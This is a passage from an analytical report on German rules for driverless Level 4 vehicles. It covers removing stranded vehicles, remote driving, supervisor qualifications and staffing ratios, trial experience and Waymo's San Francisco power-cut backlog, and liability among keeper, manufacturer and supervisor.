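| Hand-held control | Within 6 metres | Walking pace | Useful only for short distances |
| Remote driving | Control station in Germany | Up to 80 km/h | Separate permits and a working system |
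| Towing | At the vehicle | That of the recovery vehicle | A recovery crew has to reach it |

The hand-held control is useful for clearing a lane. At 6 km/h, a technician can move a shuttle to a side street 200 metres away in two minutes. Driving it to a depot 5 kilometres away would take 50 minutes, with the technician walking beside it and traffic queuing behind. A shuttle that has no driver's seat and cannot drive itself will therefore usually be taken away on a recovery truck.

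On a motorway, walking within 6 metres of a vehicle in a live lane could be more dangerous than the breakdown. A keeper who runs driverless lorries on motorways should buy models with a driver's seat, and plan for towing when a fault leaves the lorry undriveable.

Section 14(3) mentions carrying a vehicle away (*Abtransport*) but gives no procedure for it. Anyone who attaches a cable to a driverless vehicle needs to know that it will not start moving. The AFGBV provides for a shutdown device to ensure this, but only for emergency crews after an accident. The Bundesrat committee that proposed the device wanted it clearly visible on the vehicle and described in the crews' rescue documents. The wording does not cover a private firm towing a vehicle after an ordinary breakdown, though the same device would help there too. Bitkom also complains about the lack of specific rules on how emergency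 crews at the scene should deal with the vehicle or its supervisor, and suggests California's protocol as a model.

### What 6 metres means for staffing the route

The AFGBV sets no arrival time, but the 6-metre limit means somebody must travel to the vehicle whenever it needs manual driving. The keeper therefore has to decide how many people to employ and where to station them.

If a keeper wants a technician to reach any stranded shuttle within 15 minutes, and raising the alarm and setting off takes three, the technician has 12 minutes to get there. At an average of 25 km/h in city traffic, the technician can cover 5 kilometres, so someone on duty must be within that distance by road of every point on the route. If the only depot is 10 kilometres away, the journey takes 24 minutes and the shuttle stands for 27. With one car approaching every ten seconds, about 160 drivers would have to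 get past it in that time.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a compact shuttle route is easier to run than a taxi service across a large city. A large area needs several crews, even at night, when few vehicles may be running and each crew has little to do. Technicians could clean vehicles and do daily inspections between call-outs, which would make the network of crews cheaper.

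"Without delay" forbids only culpable hesitation. A technician stuck in a traffic jam has not broken the rule, but a keeper who stations the only technician 40 kilometres from the route may well have. The authority that approves the operating area could set a maximum arrival time, as with the supervisor's response time.

### Driving from a control station

With remote driving, nobody would have to travel to the stopped vehicle. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr opened public roads to remote driving in December 2025 through an ordinance, the StVFernLV, which expires on 30 November 2030. A person steering from a control station counts as the vehicle's driver for as long as they control it or are required to control it.

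The control station must stay in a fixed place during the drive and needs hand and foot controls. For cars and light vans, the forward view must span at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. The station plays sounds from around the vehicle, which the remote driver cannot switch off. The remote driver takes a breath alcohol test before work, and the station monitors the driver's presence and attention during the drive. If the remote driver leaves the seat or ignores the station's warnings, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition.

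The main technical problem is latency, the delay in sending pictures to the control station and commands back. The ordinance limits the total delay, from camera to screen and from the remote driver's controls to the vehicle's actuators, to 0.2 seconds unless additional safeguards apply. It also expresses the delay as a distance, the *Fahrtverzug*, which is how far the vehicle travels without control because of the latency. At 50 km/h and 0.2 seconds, this is 2.78 metres.

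If the latency rises, the system must display a lower maximum speed that brings the distance back to its previous value:

permitted speed = current speed × 0.2 seconds ÷ measured latency

At 50 km/h and a latency of 0.25 seconds, the calculation gives 40 km/h. If the latency stays the same, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed, which gives 32 km/h and then about 26. A connection that is only slightly too slow will gradually bring the vehicle close to a halt. This is cautious, but a vehicle that keeps slowing on a fast road is also a danger.

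The vehicle must also detect by itself when it loses a vital data connection or a system it needs for driving. It must then reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others, but the automation it uses for this may be below Level 3. A Level 4 vehicle should have a much better fallback, unless its own driving system has failed.

### Whether a remote driver may recover a Level 4 vehicle

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), an English version of the draft ordinance, gives the example of a remote driver taking over when an autonomous vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area. Researchers call this "event-based remote driving". As Shi and colleagues describe it, a Level 4 vehicle requests a remote driver when it cannot resolve a situation, and the driver controls it for a limited time or distance before handing the driving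 back to the vehicle.

The enacted ordinance has no special rule for this handover. It leaves sections 1a to 1k of the StVG untouched, so the vehicle needs one set of permissions for driving itself and another for remote driving. The remote-driving permissions include a separate KBA permit and a separate approved operating area. At the edge of the self-driving area, remote driving helps only if the remote-driving area extends further. The keeper must also commission an independent study of the remote driving and submit a final report 36 months after registration. Meeting these requirements takes a lot of work, though the vehicle may need remote driving only a few times a month.

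A purpose-built shuttle with no driver's seat will also be much harder to qualify than a robotaxi based on a normal car. Apart from its remote-driving equipment, the vehicle needs an EU type approval or an ordinary German permit, and it may not deviate from the usual vehicle safety requirements. The ordinance even requires a notice with an emergency telephone number on the window beside the driver's seat.

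A remote driver may take over a vehicle that has both sets of permits and has stopped without a defect. The supervisor must first investigate the stop, because driving away ends the minimal risk condition.

After a defect, a remote driver probably may not move the vehicle. Section 14(3) AFGBV requires manual driving under the annex, which lets the driver stay outside the vehicle only at walking pace and within 6 metres. This special permission would be pointless if the annex already allowed remote driving, even though a remote driver is legally a driver and the annex requires only a seat in the vehicle, without stating that anyone must sit in it. The StVFernLV also lists the rules it departs from, and the AFGBV is not among them. Many defects would rule out remote driving anyway, because it may begin only after a diagnosis of the whole system has found no safety-relevant fault.

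If the defective vehicle endangers traffic, however, the duty to remove it applies regardless of the rule on manual driving, so a remote driver could arguably take it off the road if the diagnosis permits. The odd result is that a remote driver may move a robotaxi with a failed side sensor out of a busy lane but not out of a quiet lay-by.

The 6-metre rule was reasonable in 2022, when no ordinance governed remote driving, but it is harder to defend now. At 6 km/h with 0.2 seconds of latency, a vehicle travels 33 centimetres without control, which is tolerable for a short move to the kerb. A technician beside the vehicle can see things that its cameras miss, such as a child crouching by a wheel, but might take 27 minutes to arrive. The ministry could at least allow remote driving at walking pace after defects that do not affect the brakes, the steering or the cameras the remote driver needs.

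The legal basis of the StVFernLV, the remote driving ordinance, may not be secure. According to *Germany*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the ministry based the ordinance on a clause for temporary experiments, which the Conference of Transport Ministers had called unsuitable in October 2024. The clause requires the ordinance to prevent risks to road safety, and the firm names delays, transmission errors and the driver's distance from the vehicle as problems. A keeper should therefore not rely on remote driving alone to clear a road.

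### One person in both roles

The subheading of heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* (2025) describes the subject as "teleoperation by technical supervisors", which merges two jobs that German law treats separately.

Neither ordinance forbids one person from being both a technical supervisor and a remote driver. That person would have to meet the requirements for both roles, including direct employment by the vehicle's keeper, which the StVFernLV requires for remote drivers. A supervisor could then investigate a stop, move to a control station and drive the vehicle away. They would become its driver when they took control and a supervisor again after handing it back.

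A remote driver may not drive two vehicles at once, but the StVFernLV does not expressly forbid supervising a second vehicle while driving the first. In practice this would be a bad arrangement, because if another shuttle stops and its passengers need to hear from someone without delay, the driver must either keep them waiting or divert attention from the road. The keeper should let a technical supervisor drive remotely only if a colleague first takes over the rest of the fleet.

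### How far the vehicle has to go

Bitkom objects to the duty to remove a dangerous vehicle from the road space (*Straßenraum*) immediately. It argues that a stranded vehicle can be safe without leaving the road space, and that moving it at once could create unnecessary logistical work. It wants these vehicles treated like ordinary ones, which drivers may leave parked properly and safely at the roadside.

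Bitkom is right about the destination. If a technician moves a shuttle from a traffic lane into a legal parking bay, the danger is over, and fetching a recovery truck at once would achieve nothing. The wording is still a problem, because a parking bay is normally part of the road space. But the duty depends on the vehicle endangering traffic, so the sensible reading is that the duty ends once the vehicle is no longer a danger.

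The comparison with ordinary vehicles is weaker when it comes to time, because a driver whose car breaks down can wave to approaching traffic and ask someone to help push the car aside, while an empty shuttle has to wait for a technician. Bitkom itself points out that the breakdown rules in the StVO, including the warning triangle rule, assume a human driver, and that no provision puts the driving system or the supervisor in that driver's place. Applying those rules unchanged would therefore leave the gap that worried the Bundesrat's committee.

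The ministry could solve this by requiring removal without delay "to a place where the vehicle no longer endangers traffic". Keepers would then not have to send a recovery truck for a shuttle that is already safely parked, but they would still need someone close enough to move one that has stopped in a live lane.

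## Staffing the supervision, and what studies and trials show

A keeper who stations technicians along the route must still staff the control room. The AFGBV sets strict rules on who may work there, but neither it nor the StVG limits how many vehicles each person may supervise.

### Who may supervise

Under section 14(1) of the AFGBV, a technical supervisor needs at least a bachelor's degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering, or a qualification as a state-certified technician in one of these fields. The supervisor must also have completed the manufacturer's training on the vehicle and hold a driving licence for the vehicle's class. For a shuttle with more than eight passenger seats, this normally means a bus licence, even for a supervisor who only works remotely.

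The supervisor must also be reliable, which rules out anyone with more than three penalty points. The clause refers to points in the driving licence register, but Germany records them in the register of driver fitness, so the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr seems to have named the wrong register.

The list of subjects leaves out computer science, so a programmer who wrote part of the driving software would not qualify with that degree alone. An aircraft engineer who had never worked with road vehicles would qualify after the manufacturer's course, but a dispatcher with 20 years' experience in a bus company's control room would not.

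The dispatcher could still work as a helper, which requires at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade but no degree. Helpers may drive a stranded vehicle and, if they have the right licence, release manoeuvres. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in any important changes to it. The course ends with a practical test on simulated disruptions, and the supervisor documents that they have passed.

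It is unclear whether supervisors need this yearly training themselves. Section 14(1) requires only a completed course, and the supervisor must document the results of the yearly training, which suggests that it is meant for helpers. On that reading, a supervisor who took the course in 2026 could still be releasing manoeuvres in 2030 with no further training, despite many software updates, while a helper would have passed four more tests. A careful keeper would have both trained every year.

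The ordinance also does not limit the number of helpers or require the supervisor to be in the same room as them. One engineer with ten helpers might satisfy the wording. But section 14(3) assigns the investigation after a stop to the supervisor, so if three vehicles stop with faults at once, two may have to wait for the engineer.

### Whether the job needs an engineer

Bitkom argues that a general degree does not show that somebody can work safely with a particular driving system. In its view, the degree requirement excludes capable people and burdens companies without making supervision measurably safer. Bitkom also objects that section 14 combines different tasks in one role, citing the SAE's standard, which separates remote assistance for vehicles from dealing with people. Calming a frightened passenger does take different skills from interpreting a steering fault.

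Other companies have made similar complaints. In a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering, cited by the Bundestag's research services, companies considered the qualifications required of supervisors and maintenance staff too high. Also in 2024, the car parts supplier Continental asked for simpler monitoring duties, arguing that widespread testing and series operation were otherwise inconceivable.

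Bitkom also wants a company to be able to act as technical supervisor, with employees carrying out the duties on its behalf. The proposal follows the British "No User in Charge operator", an organisation responsible for driverless vehicles. Having a company in the role would make it easier to divide the work and to cover shifts and illness.

The case for an engineer is strongest after a fault, when a mistake in the investigation could return a vehicle with failing brakes to traffic. An engineer is more likely to notice that restarting a computer has cleared the error message without fixing the cause. There is also good reason to have a named person, because somebody has to be able to refuse to release a vehicle even when the timetable is slipping, and without clear roles each employee may assume that a colleague has checked.

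The case for requiring a degree is much weaker for routine releases. Judging whether a van is parked takes traffic experience more than mechanical engineering knowledge, and the rule on helpers already reflects this. That rule also weakens Bitkom's complaint about excluded staff, because a keeper can staff most desks with experienced dispatchers. A sensible reform would require an engineer to be available for faults, let trained dispatchers do the rest in their own right, and hold the company responsible for having enough of both. Each vehicle should still have one named person responsible for it on every shift.

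A small operator, such as a rural bus company with three shuttles, may also be unable to keep a qualified engineer on duty from early morning to late evening. Sharing a control room with other companies would help, but the VDV, the association of German transport companies, told the government in 2025 that it was still unclear who is responsible and liable when partners in a joint project rely on each other's qualifications.

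### How many vehicles one person may supervise

German law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The StVG defines the supervisor as the person who can deactivate "this vehicle", but the same person could have that role for, say, 40 other vehicles. Sections 13 and 14 of the AFGBV, which cover staffing, contain no ratio either. This fits the idea that the supervisor checks a vehicle only when it sends a signal. There would be little point in removing the driver if every vehicle needed its own supervisor.

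The authority that approves the operating area can limit the number of vehicles per supervisor, because it checks the keeper's staffing and may attach conditions to the approval. It could, for example, allow no more than ten at first and raise the number after six months without long delays. But since the law gives no figure, two federal states could set quite different limits for the same model of shuttle.

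If 50 vehicles together send 25 requests an hour and each request takes two minutes on average, one supervisor is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. The average request would then wait about ten minutes before the supervisor looked at it.

The wait is so long because requests do not arrive at neat intervals. Three may come within a minute, and a supervisor with only ten spare minutes an hour takes a long time to catch up. For one supervisor, queueing theory gives this formula:

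average wait = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number one person can handle per hour. With λ = 25 and μ = 30, the wait is 25 ÷ (30 × 5), or one sixth of an hour. As λ approaches μ, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows very quickly.

When two supervisors share the queue, only about a quarter of requests arrive while both are busy. Dividing that probability (0.245) by the spare capacity of 35 requests an hour gives an average wait of about 25 seconds.

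| Supervisors | Average time per request | Share of time each is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 42% | 43 seconds |
| 1 | 2 minutes | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 3 minutes | Overloaded | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 42% | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 3 minutes | 63% | 1.9 minutes |

All the rows assume 25 requests an hour, and the averages include requests with no wait. Some waits are much longer than the average. With one supervisor and two minutes per request, more than a third of requests wait longer than ten minutes and about 7% longer than half an hour.

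The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that handling times vary widely around their average, following an exponential distribution, and that supervisors answer in order of arrival and take no breaks. If every request took exactly two minutes, the average wait with one supervisor would halve to five minutes. The formula also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many vehicles are waiting. In a closed fleet of 50, a waiting vehicle sends no new requests, which reduces the wait to about five and a half minutes, still a long time for a shuttle to block a lane.

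A control room also should not answer requests in order of arrival, because a passenger who has collapsed could then have to wait behind less urgent requests from parked vans.

A fixed legal ratio of vehicles to supervisors would be a poor solution, because the wait also depends on the size of the control room. If the fleet doubles to 100 vehicles and the keeper employs two supervisors, each still has 50 vehicles and the same amount of work, but the average wait falls from ten minutes to about four and a half because one can help while the other is busy. Authorities would do better to set a maximum waiting time and let the keeper work out how many supervisors it needs. This is another reason for small operators to share a control room.

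The assumption that requests arrive at random times is the most likely to fail. A burst water main, a football match or a sudden snowfall can make many vehicles ask for help together. If 20 vehicles send a request at once and two supervisors each take two minutes per request, the last two vehicles wait 18 minutes; if all 50 do, the last two wait 48 minutes. A staffing plan based on average demand will therefore provide too few supervisors during such events, when the city most needs clear roads.

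### A workplace experiment for the German role

The two minutes in the calculation are a guess. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) provides a better estimate, based on timing people at a prototype control desk designed for the German supervisor's role. Most of the team worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig.

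The desk had six screens and a touchscreen. The top row showed the vehicle's camera images, and the row below showed its technical state, the list of requests and a map. The analysis covered 34 people aged 23 to 31, four of them women. Technical problems had made the data of seven others unusable. All 34 had a degree in one of the subjects that the AFGBV requires.

Each participant dealt with three simulated situations. In the first, a vehicle had stopped at a puddle because buildings reflected in the water looked like an obstacle, and the participant had to let the vehicle continue. In the second, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant marked a path around it using the oncoming lane. In the third, the road was closed, and the participant chose among several alternative routes.

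In some trials, the participants also did a memory task to imitate other work. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that.

| Situation | Time to accept the request | Time to resolve it afterwards | Workload, from no memory task to the harder one (scale 1–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 6.2–7.1 s | 29–34 s | 6.4 to 10.1 |
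| Parked vehicle | 6.2–7.6 s | 47–54 s | 6.7 to 10.3 |
| Closed road | 5.9–6.4 s | 45–54 s | 6.6 to 10.6 |

The times are averages, and the ranges cover the trials with and without a memory task. Getting past the parked vehicle took about a minute in total. If real requests took no longer than that, one supervisor could answer requests from the fleet of 50 with an average wait of about 43 seconds.

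Real requests will probably take longer to handle. After a stop, a German supervisor has to speak to passengers and document why the vehicle stopped, and the participants did neither. They also expected a request, because each one appeared only 25 seconds into the trial, and they had practised all three situations with the experimenter. A supervisor who has gone two hours without a request at four in the morning may well need more than seven seconds to react.

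The memory task did not measurably slow the participants' first reaction. But the harder version slowed their work on the request by about seven seconds compared with the easier one, and their rating of how well they understood the situation fell from about 7.6 to 6.0 on a scale from −5 to 13. Practice may have hidden part of the effect, because every participant did the trials without a memory task first. This could explain why they were slightly faster with the easier memory task than with none.

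Schrank and colleagues questioned whether people who assist vehicles should have additional duties, and recommended having somebody else talk with passengers. This supports Bitkom's argument for separate roles. The StVG gives both tasks to the supervisor, but the keeper can already separate them in practice by putting a helper in charge of the passengers.

The experiment measured participants' speed on the main tasks, but not whether their decisions were right. It reports accuracy only for the memory task, where between 93% and 99% of answers were correct. In all three situations the right response was to help the vehicle continue, so somebody who approved everything without looking would have done well. The study therefore cannot show how often supervisors would approve an unsafe manoeuvre out of habit. It also cannot show whether the job needs an engineer, because there were no dispatchers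 to compare. A follow-up should include dispatchers and some unsafe proposals, and last a whole shift.

In 2025, Wolf and colleagues, who proposed the category of remote intervention, also studied how to divide the work. They examined training documents for safety drivers, conducted interviews and visited two routes, then discussed control-room tasks with specialists in teleoperation, vehicle testing, fleet operation and mobile networks. They propose a remote operator who handles one vehicle at a time and a fleet manager who watches the others, sorts incoming requests and answers emergency calls. A field operator goes to the vehicle if remote help fails.

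Wolf and colleagues cite Dix and colleagues' argument that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at once, because understanding a traffic scene takes too much concentration. They accept that one person might fill both roles in a small fleet. Their framework rests on expert judgement and does not include response times or error rates.

The division makes sense for a fleet of 50, because a supervisor who is marking a path round a van should not also have to decide which of four other alarms is urgent. A village with two shuttles, however, would save no staff by replacing two drivers with two people in a control room.

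### Trials and permits in Germany

Germany has little experience with remote supervision. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) pointed out in September that German law already allows robotaxis in principle. But on 27 April 2026 the KBA told the Bundestag's research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, the first of the three permissions that regular service requires. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for trials of Level 3 or Level 4 functions. About 15 test projects with buses and shuttles were running in public transport, and no company had turned a Level 4 pilot into a regular service.

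In July the KBA also allowed the Chinese company Momenta to test Level 4 vehicles in city traffic throughout Germany, according to *Momenta erhält deutschlandweite Zulassung für Testfahrten der Stufe 4* (2026). In November the BumbleB shuttle received a trial permit for a public road, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026).

During trials, the supervisor who monitors an autonomous vehicle must be on site, and somebody there must be able to override it, so a company with a trial permit cannot rely on remote supervision. For automated functions, a driver must do the monitoring. These requirements are in section 16, from which the KBA cannot exempt a trial, although it can grant exemptions from many other rules. "On site" does not necessarily mean inside the vehicle, but Bitkom reports that in practice somebody has to be physically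 present the whole time.

Judging by the KBA's figures and the later permits, no German service runs with remote supervision alone. The trials can show how well the vehicles drive, but they provide little evidence on whether one person in a control room can supervise ten of them.

Bitkom wants driverless tests to be allowed in two steps. Companies could first run them after the vehicle has its operating permit but before the authority has approved the area. Later, a trial permit could cover driverless journeys for a fixed group of registered passengers. Bitkom argues that passengers behave differently when no staff are on board. This is plausible, and it matters for the control room's workload, because a passenger who would ask a safety driver about a strange noise will call the supervisor instead.

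The existing rules already offer a cautious alternative, in which the authority may approve an operating area but forbid the keeper to carry passengers or goods for an initial period. A keeper whose vehicle has an operating permit could then run it empty for some months, supervised only from the control room, though this would not show how passengers behave. The main obstacle is the operating permit, which no vehicle had in April.

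Data from the trials could also be useful if the KBA published it. Under section 16, an applicant's development concept must provide for data on how often the vehicle needed a release for an alternative manoeuvre, how long the releases lasted, and when somebody switched the driving function on or off. The KBA may use the data to develop better rules. Even an annual table of releases per hour of driving would help keepers and authorities estimate how many supervisors a fleet needs. The figures would be better than a guess, though they might be too low because a person on site can solve some problems informally.

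In Berlin on 9 June 2026, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, simulated the road test for approving an operating area. The vehicle was EDGAR, a research car from the Technical University of Munich. Auto Bild (2026), in *So macht ein Robotaxi den Führerschein*, called it a driving test for robotaxis.

LKZ's *Fahrerlos durch die Staustadt Berlin?* (2026) reports that the minivan completed the drive and that a driver no longer has to intervene. But the drive was a demonstration, and completing it did not authorize the minivan to carry passengers. It also tested the vehicle more than the people supervising it remotely. A similar test for the control room could send the supervisor five requests at once, including one that should be refused. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* reports that the technology is expected to enter service in 2028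 at the earliest, with several hurdles to clear before it spreads across the country.

Several companies want to move sooner. In the spring, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were aiming to launch Level 4 robotaxis for business customers in Germany during 2026. Mercedes-Benz planned to use its S-Class and Volkswagen the ID. Buzz AD, an electric van. A Berlin start-up converts the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a roof kit of sensors, cameras and computers. According to *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* (Kugoth, 2026), the start-up's cars already drive without a safety driver in Tallinn, but in Germany it has only planned on-demand bus pilots in Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg.

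Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has plans for Munich. Its record in the United States may help to persuade German authorities, but it would still need all the same permissions. During trials its cars would need somebody on site, and in regular service its remote staff would have to meet the requirements of section 14. Staff without an engineering or technician qualification could work only as helpers to a qualified supervisor.

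### What driverless fleets abroad show

The best evidence on remote staffing comes from the United States, where robotaxis have carried passengers without a safety driver for years. The companies publish few figures, and they count requests in different ways.

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average. Cruise told the broadcaster CNBC that month that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It said that a car requested help every four to five miles, but that the cars resolved many of these requests themselves before anyone answered.

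In the illustrative fleet of 50, each vehicle needs help for one minute an hour, or 1.7% of the time. If that share rose to 2%, a single supervisor would be busy without a break and the queue would keep growing. At 4%, the same would be true with two supervisors. A keeper whose vehicles perform like Cruise's in 2023 would therefore need at least three people on duty for 50 vehicles, and more to cover breaks.

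Waymo appears to manage with fewer. It told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The number of active cars per assistant is lower, because not all the cars are on the road at once. Still, the figures suggest that a good driving system can greatly reduce the need for help, and that a ratio suited to one manufacturer may be dangerous or wasteful for another.

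Waymo also provides the clearest example of many requests arriving at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at many junctions, some in the way of other traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the late answers added to the congestion. Staffing that was adequate on an ordinary Saturday was too low when the same problem occurred all over the city.

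Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. For a large fleet, this is better than keeping dozens of people on standby for a rare event.

Some of this also applies in Germany. When traffic lights fail there, the priority signs apply or, if there are none, vehicles give way to traffic from the right. A German vehicle should be able to cross lawfully without a release, provided it can tell that the light is off and not just hidden by sun glare, which an approval test could check.

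In other respects, a German fleet would recover more slowly. A Waymo assistant can confirm that the junction is clear and turn to the next car, while a German supervisor must also carry out the duties that follow a minimal risk condition. If those duties take three minutes per vehicle, two supervisors would need 75 minutes to get all 50 vehicles moving again. The investigation can wait where stopped vehicles endanger traffic, so the queue would be shorter at busy junctions.

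A power cut can also disable mobile phone masts once their batteries run out, and adding supervisors does not help if they cannot connect to the vehicles. Before approving a large fleet, the authority should therefore ask the keeper how many vehicles could be stranded at once, who would go out to move them, and how quickly the keeper could stop sending out more vehicles.

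## Duties and liability of manufacturer, keeper and supervisor

When a driverless vehicle injures someone, German law makes the keeper pay, even if nobody was at fault. The keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Fault depends largely on the duties that section 1f of the StVG gives to the manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor.

### What the manufacturer must prove

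Throughout the vehicle's development and service life, the manufacturer must prove to the KBA and the state authority that it has secured the vehicle's electronics, and any electronics connected to them, against attack. It must also assess the vehicle's risks, prove that it has protected critical parts against the dangers it found, and show that the radio link is secure enough for autonomous driving.

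If the manufacturer discovers tampering, such as unauthorised access to the radio link, it must tell both authorities without delay and take action. The federal government gave a recall as an example of such action.

The manufacturer's declaration that the vehicle meets the legal requirements is binding. In 2021 the KBA could not yet test all of these requirements because UN bodies were still drafting the relevant rules, and the government was willing to accept the declaration in place of a test for a transitional period. After an accident, a manufacturer will find it hard to argue that a vehicle had no defects if the vehicle did not perform as declared.

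### What the keeper must do

The keeper must have the autonomous driving systems serviced regularly and provide technical supervision. The AFGBV also requires a full inspection every 90 days and an extended check before each day's service that includes the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors.

The keeper also has to make sure that people follow the traffic rules that do not concern driving. The federal government listed the rules on tyres, seat belts, loads, unauthorised use and broken-down vehicles. It lets the keeper decide how to do this, and the keeper can pass the tasks to the passengers, the supervisor or another company. Kleemann and Arzt asked who puts a warning triangle behind an empty shuttle. The keeper has to arrange it, but the government did not explain how anyone would get there in time.

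The government expected these duties and the applications for operating areas to cost commercial keepers a total of about €10.5 million a year, two thirds of it for staff.

### Who pays the victim

Under section 7 of the StVG, the keeper is liable for injury and damage that the vehicle causes in operation, even if nobody was at fault. The main exception is force majeure. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages point out that a technical defect or an error by the driving system does not normally count as force majeure, because it is part of the risk of operating the vehicle.

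Section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h from this strict liability. The exemption would have covered slow autonomous shuttles, which have no driver to sue either, so the 2021 Act removed it for vehicles in autonomous operation. This seems to have left a small gap, because a technician who moves such a shuttle with a hand-held control is driving it manually. A pedestrian it hits during that move may have to prove fault.

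Hacking could create a larger gap. If somebody uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper's own fault made the use possible. Car thieves are often hard to find, but it may be impossible to find a hacker in another country. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) treats this "virtual joyride" as a separate problem when assessing the keeper's liability.

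Every keeper needs liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. For Level 4 vehicles, the policy must also cover the supervisor. The victim can also sue the supervisor personally, but this is harder than suing a driver because the victim must prove that the supervisor breached a duty intentionally or negligently. The law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise.

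| Basis of the claim | Who is liable | What the victim must prove | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability under the StVG | Keeper | That the vehicle's operation caused the damage | €10 million for death and injury, €2 million for property |
| Fault under the Civil Code | Supervisor or keeper | A negligent or intentional breach that caused the damage | None |
| Product liability, old law | Manufacturer | A defect that caused the damage | €85 million for death and injury from the same defect |
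| Product liability, new law | Manufacturer | The same, but with easier proof | None |

The StVG liability limits are twice those for ordinary cars and apply to each accident. In commercial passenger transport, the limit for death and injury rises by €600,000 for each killed or injured passenger after the eighth. The doubling dates from the 2017 rules for Level 3, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste attribute it to the greater risk of system errors. The Bundesregierung extended it to Level 4 in 2021 but saw no reason to go higher, because it did not expect Level 4 vehicles to cause greater damage than Level 3 cars.

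The general minimum cover for motor insurance is €7.5 million for death and injury, which is less than the keeper's maximum liability. German policies commonly cover far more, but the authority should check the policy's limit before it approves an operating area for a large bus.

### The new product liability law

Under product liability, the manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if the victim cannot prove fault. EU Directive 2024/2853 counts software as a product, which settles a long disagreement among lawyers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the reform for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

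The bill applied to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). Vehicles placed on the market before then will therefore generally stay under the old law. Few Level 4 vehicles in regular service are affected, since none in Germany had an operating permit in April.

*Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the medical technology association BVMed, notes that the reform also removes the upper limit on liability. This matters for driving software because thousands of vehicles may run the same version, and under the old law all the people injured by one software defect would have had to share €85 million.

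The victim also gets help with proof. The manufacturer may have to disclose evidence, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. For example, if a shuttle suddenly swerves onto an empty pavement, the victim should not have to identify the specific software error.

Industry was uneasy about the disclosure rules, and the chamber of industry and commerce, DIHK, called for procedural fairness in a statement reprinted in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut* (2026). A manufacturer has a legitimate interest in keeping its source code secret, but the victim cannot examine the system without disclosure. A court should therefore protect trade secrets by restricting who may see the evidence rather than withholding it altogether.

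Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Product liability does not cover damage to the defective vehicle itself, so a keeper whose shuttle is wrecked needs another claim, for example under the purchase contract.

### A release that injures a cyclist

The supervisor allows a shuttle to pass a parked van but overlooks an oncoming cyclist visible in the camera image. The shuttle's own check also misses the cyclist. The collision causes €60,000 in damage.

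If a supervisor releases a manoeuvre and the vehicle hits a cyclist it failed to detect, the cyclist can claim the full amount from the keeper's insurer without proving that anyone made a mistake. The supervisor is also liable, because section 1f allows the supervisor to release a manoeuvre only if it does not endanger traffic. The manufacturer is liable if a defect caused the failure to detect the cyclist. The cyclist can choose whom to sue but can be compensated only once.

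The insurer can then try to recover part of the payout from the manufacturer, arguing that the vehicle should have refused the manoeuvre. The manufacturer will reply that a trained person had the cyclist on screen and released the manoeuvre anyway. This does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist, but a court takes it into account when dividing the loss. If the court considers both sides equally responsible, the insurer recovers €30,000. The insurer normally cannot recover anything from the supervisor unless the damage was intentional, because the policy covers the supervisor too.

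The shuttle also had no right to cross the solid line, because the conditions for the release were not met. This makes little difference to the cyclist's claim. But if the shuttle had hit an oncoming car instead, the unlawful crossing would have increased the keeper's share when the court divided the damage between the two vehicles.

### A late answer and a rear-end collision

In another case, a shuttle has stopped just beyond a bend with its hazard lights on. The supervisor is on the phone to a friend and ignores the shuttle's request for four minutes. A car then hits the shuttle from behind. A passenger in the shuttle suffers €20,000 in losses, and the car's driver suffers €40,000.

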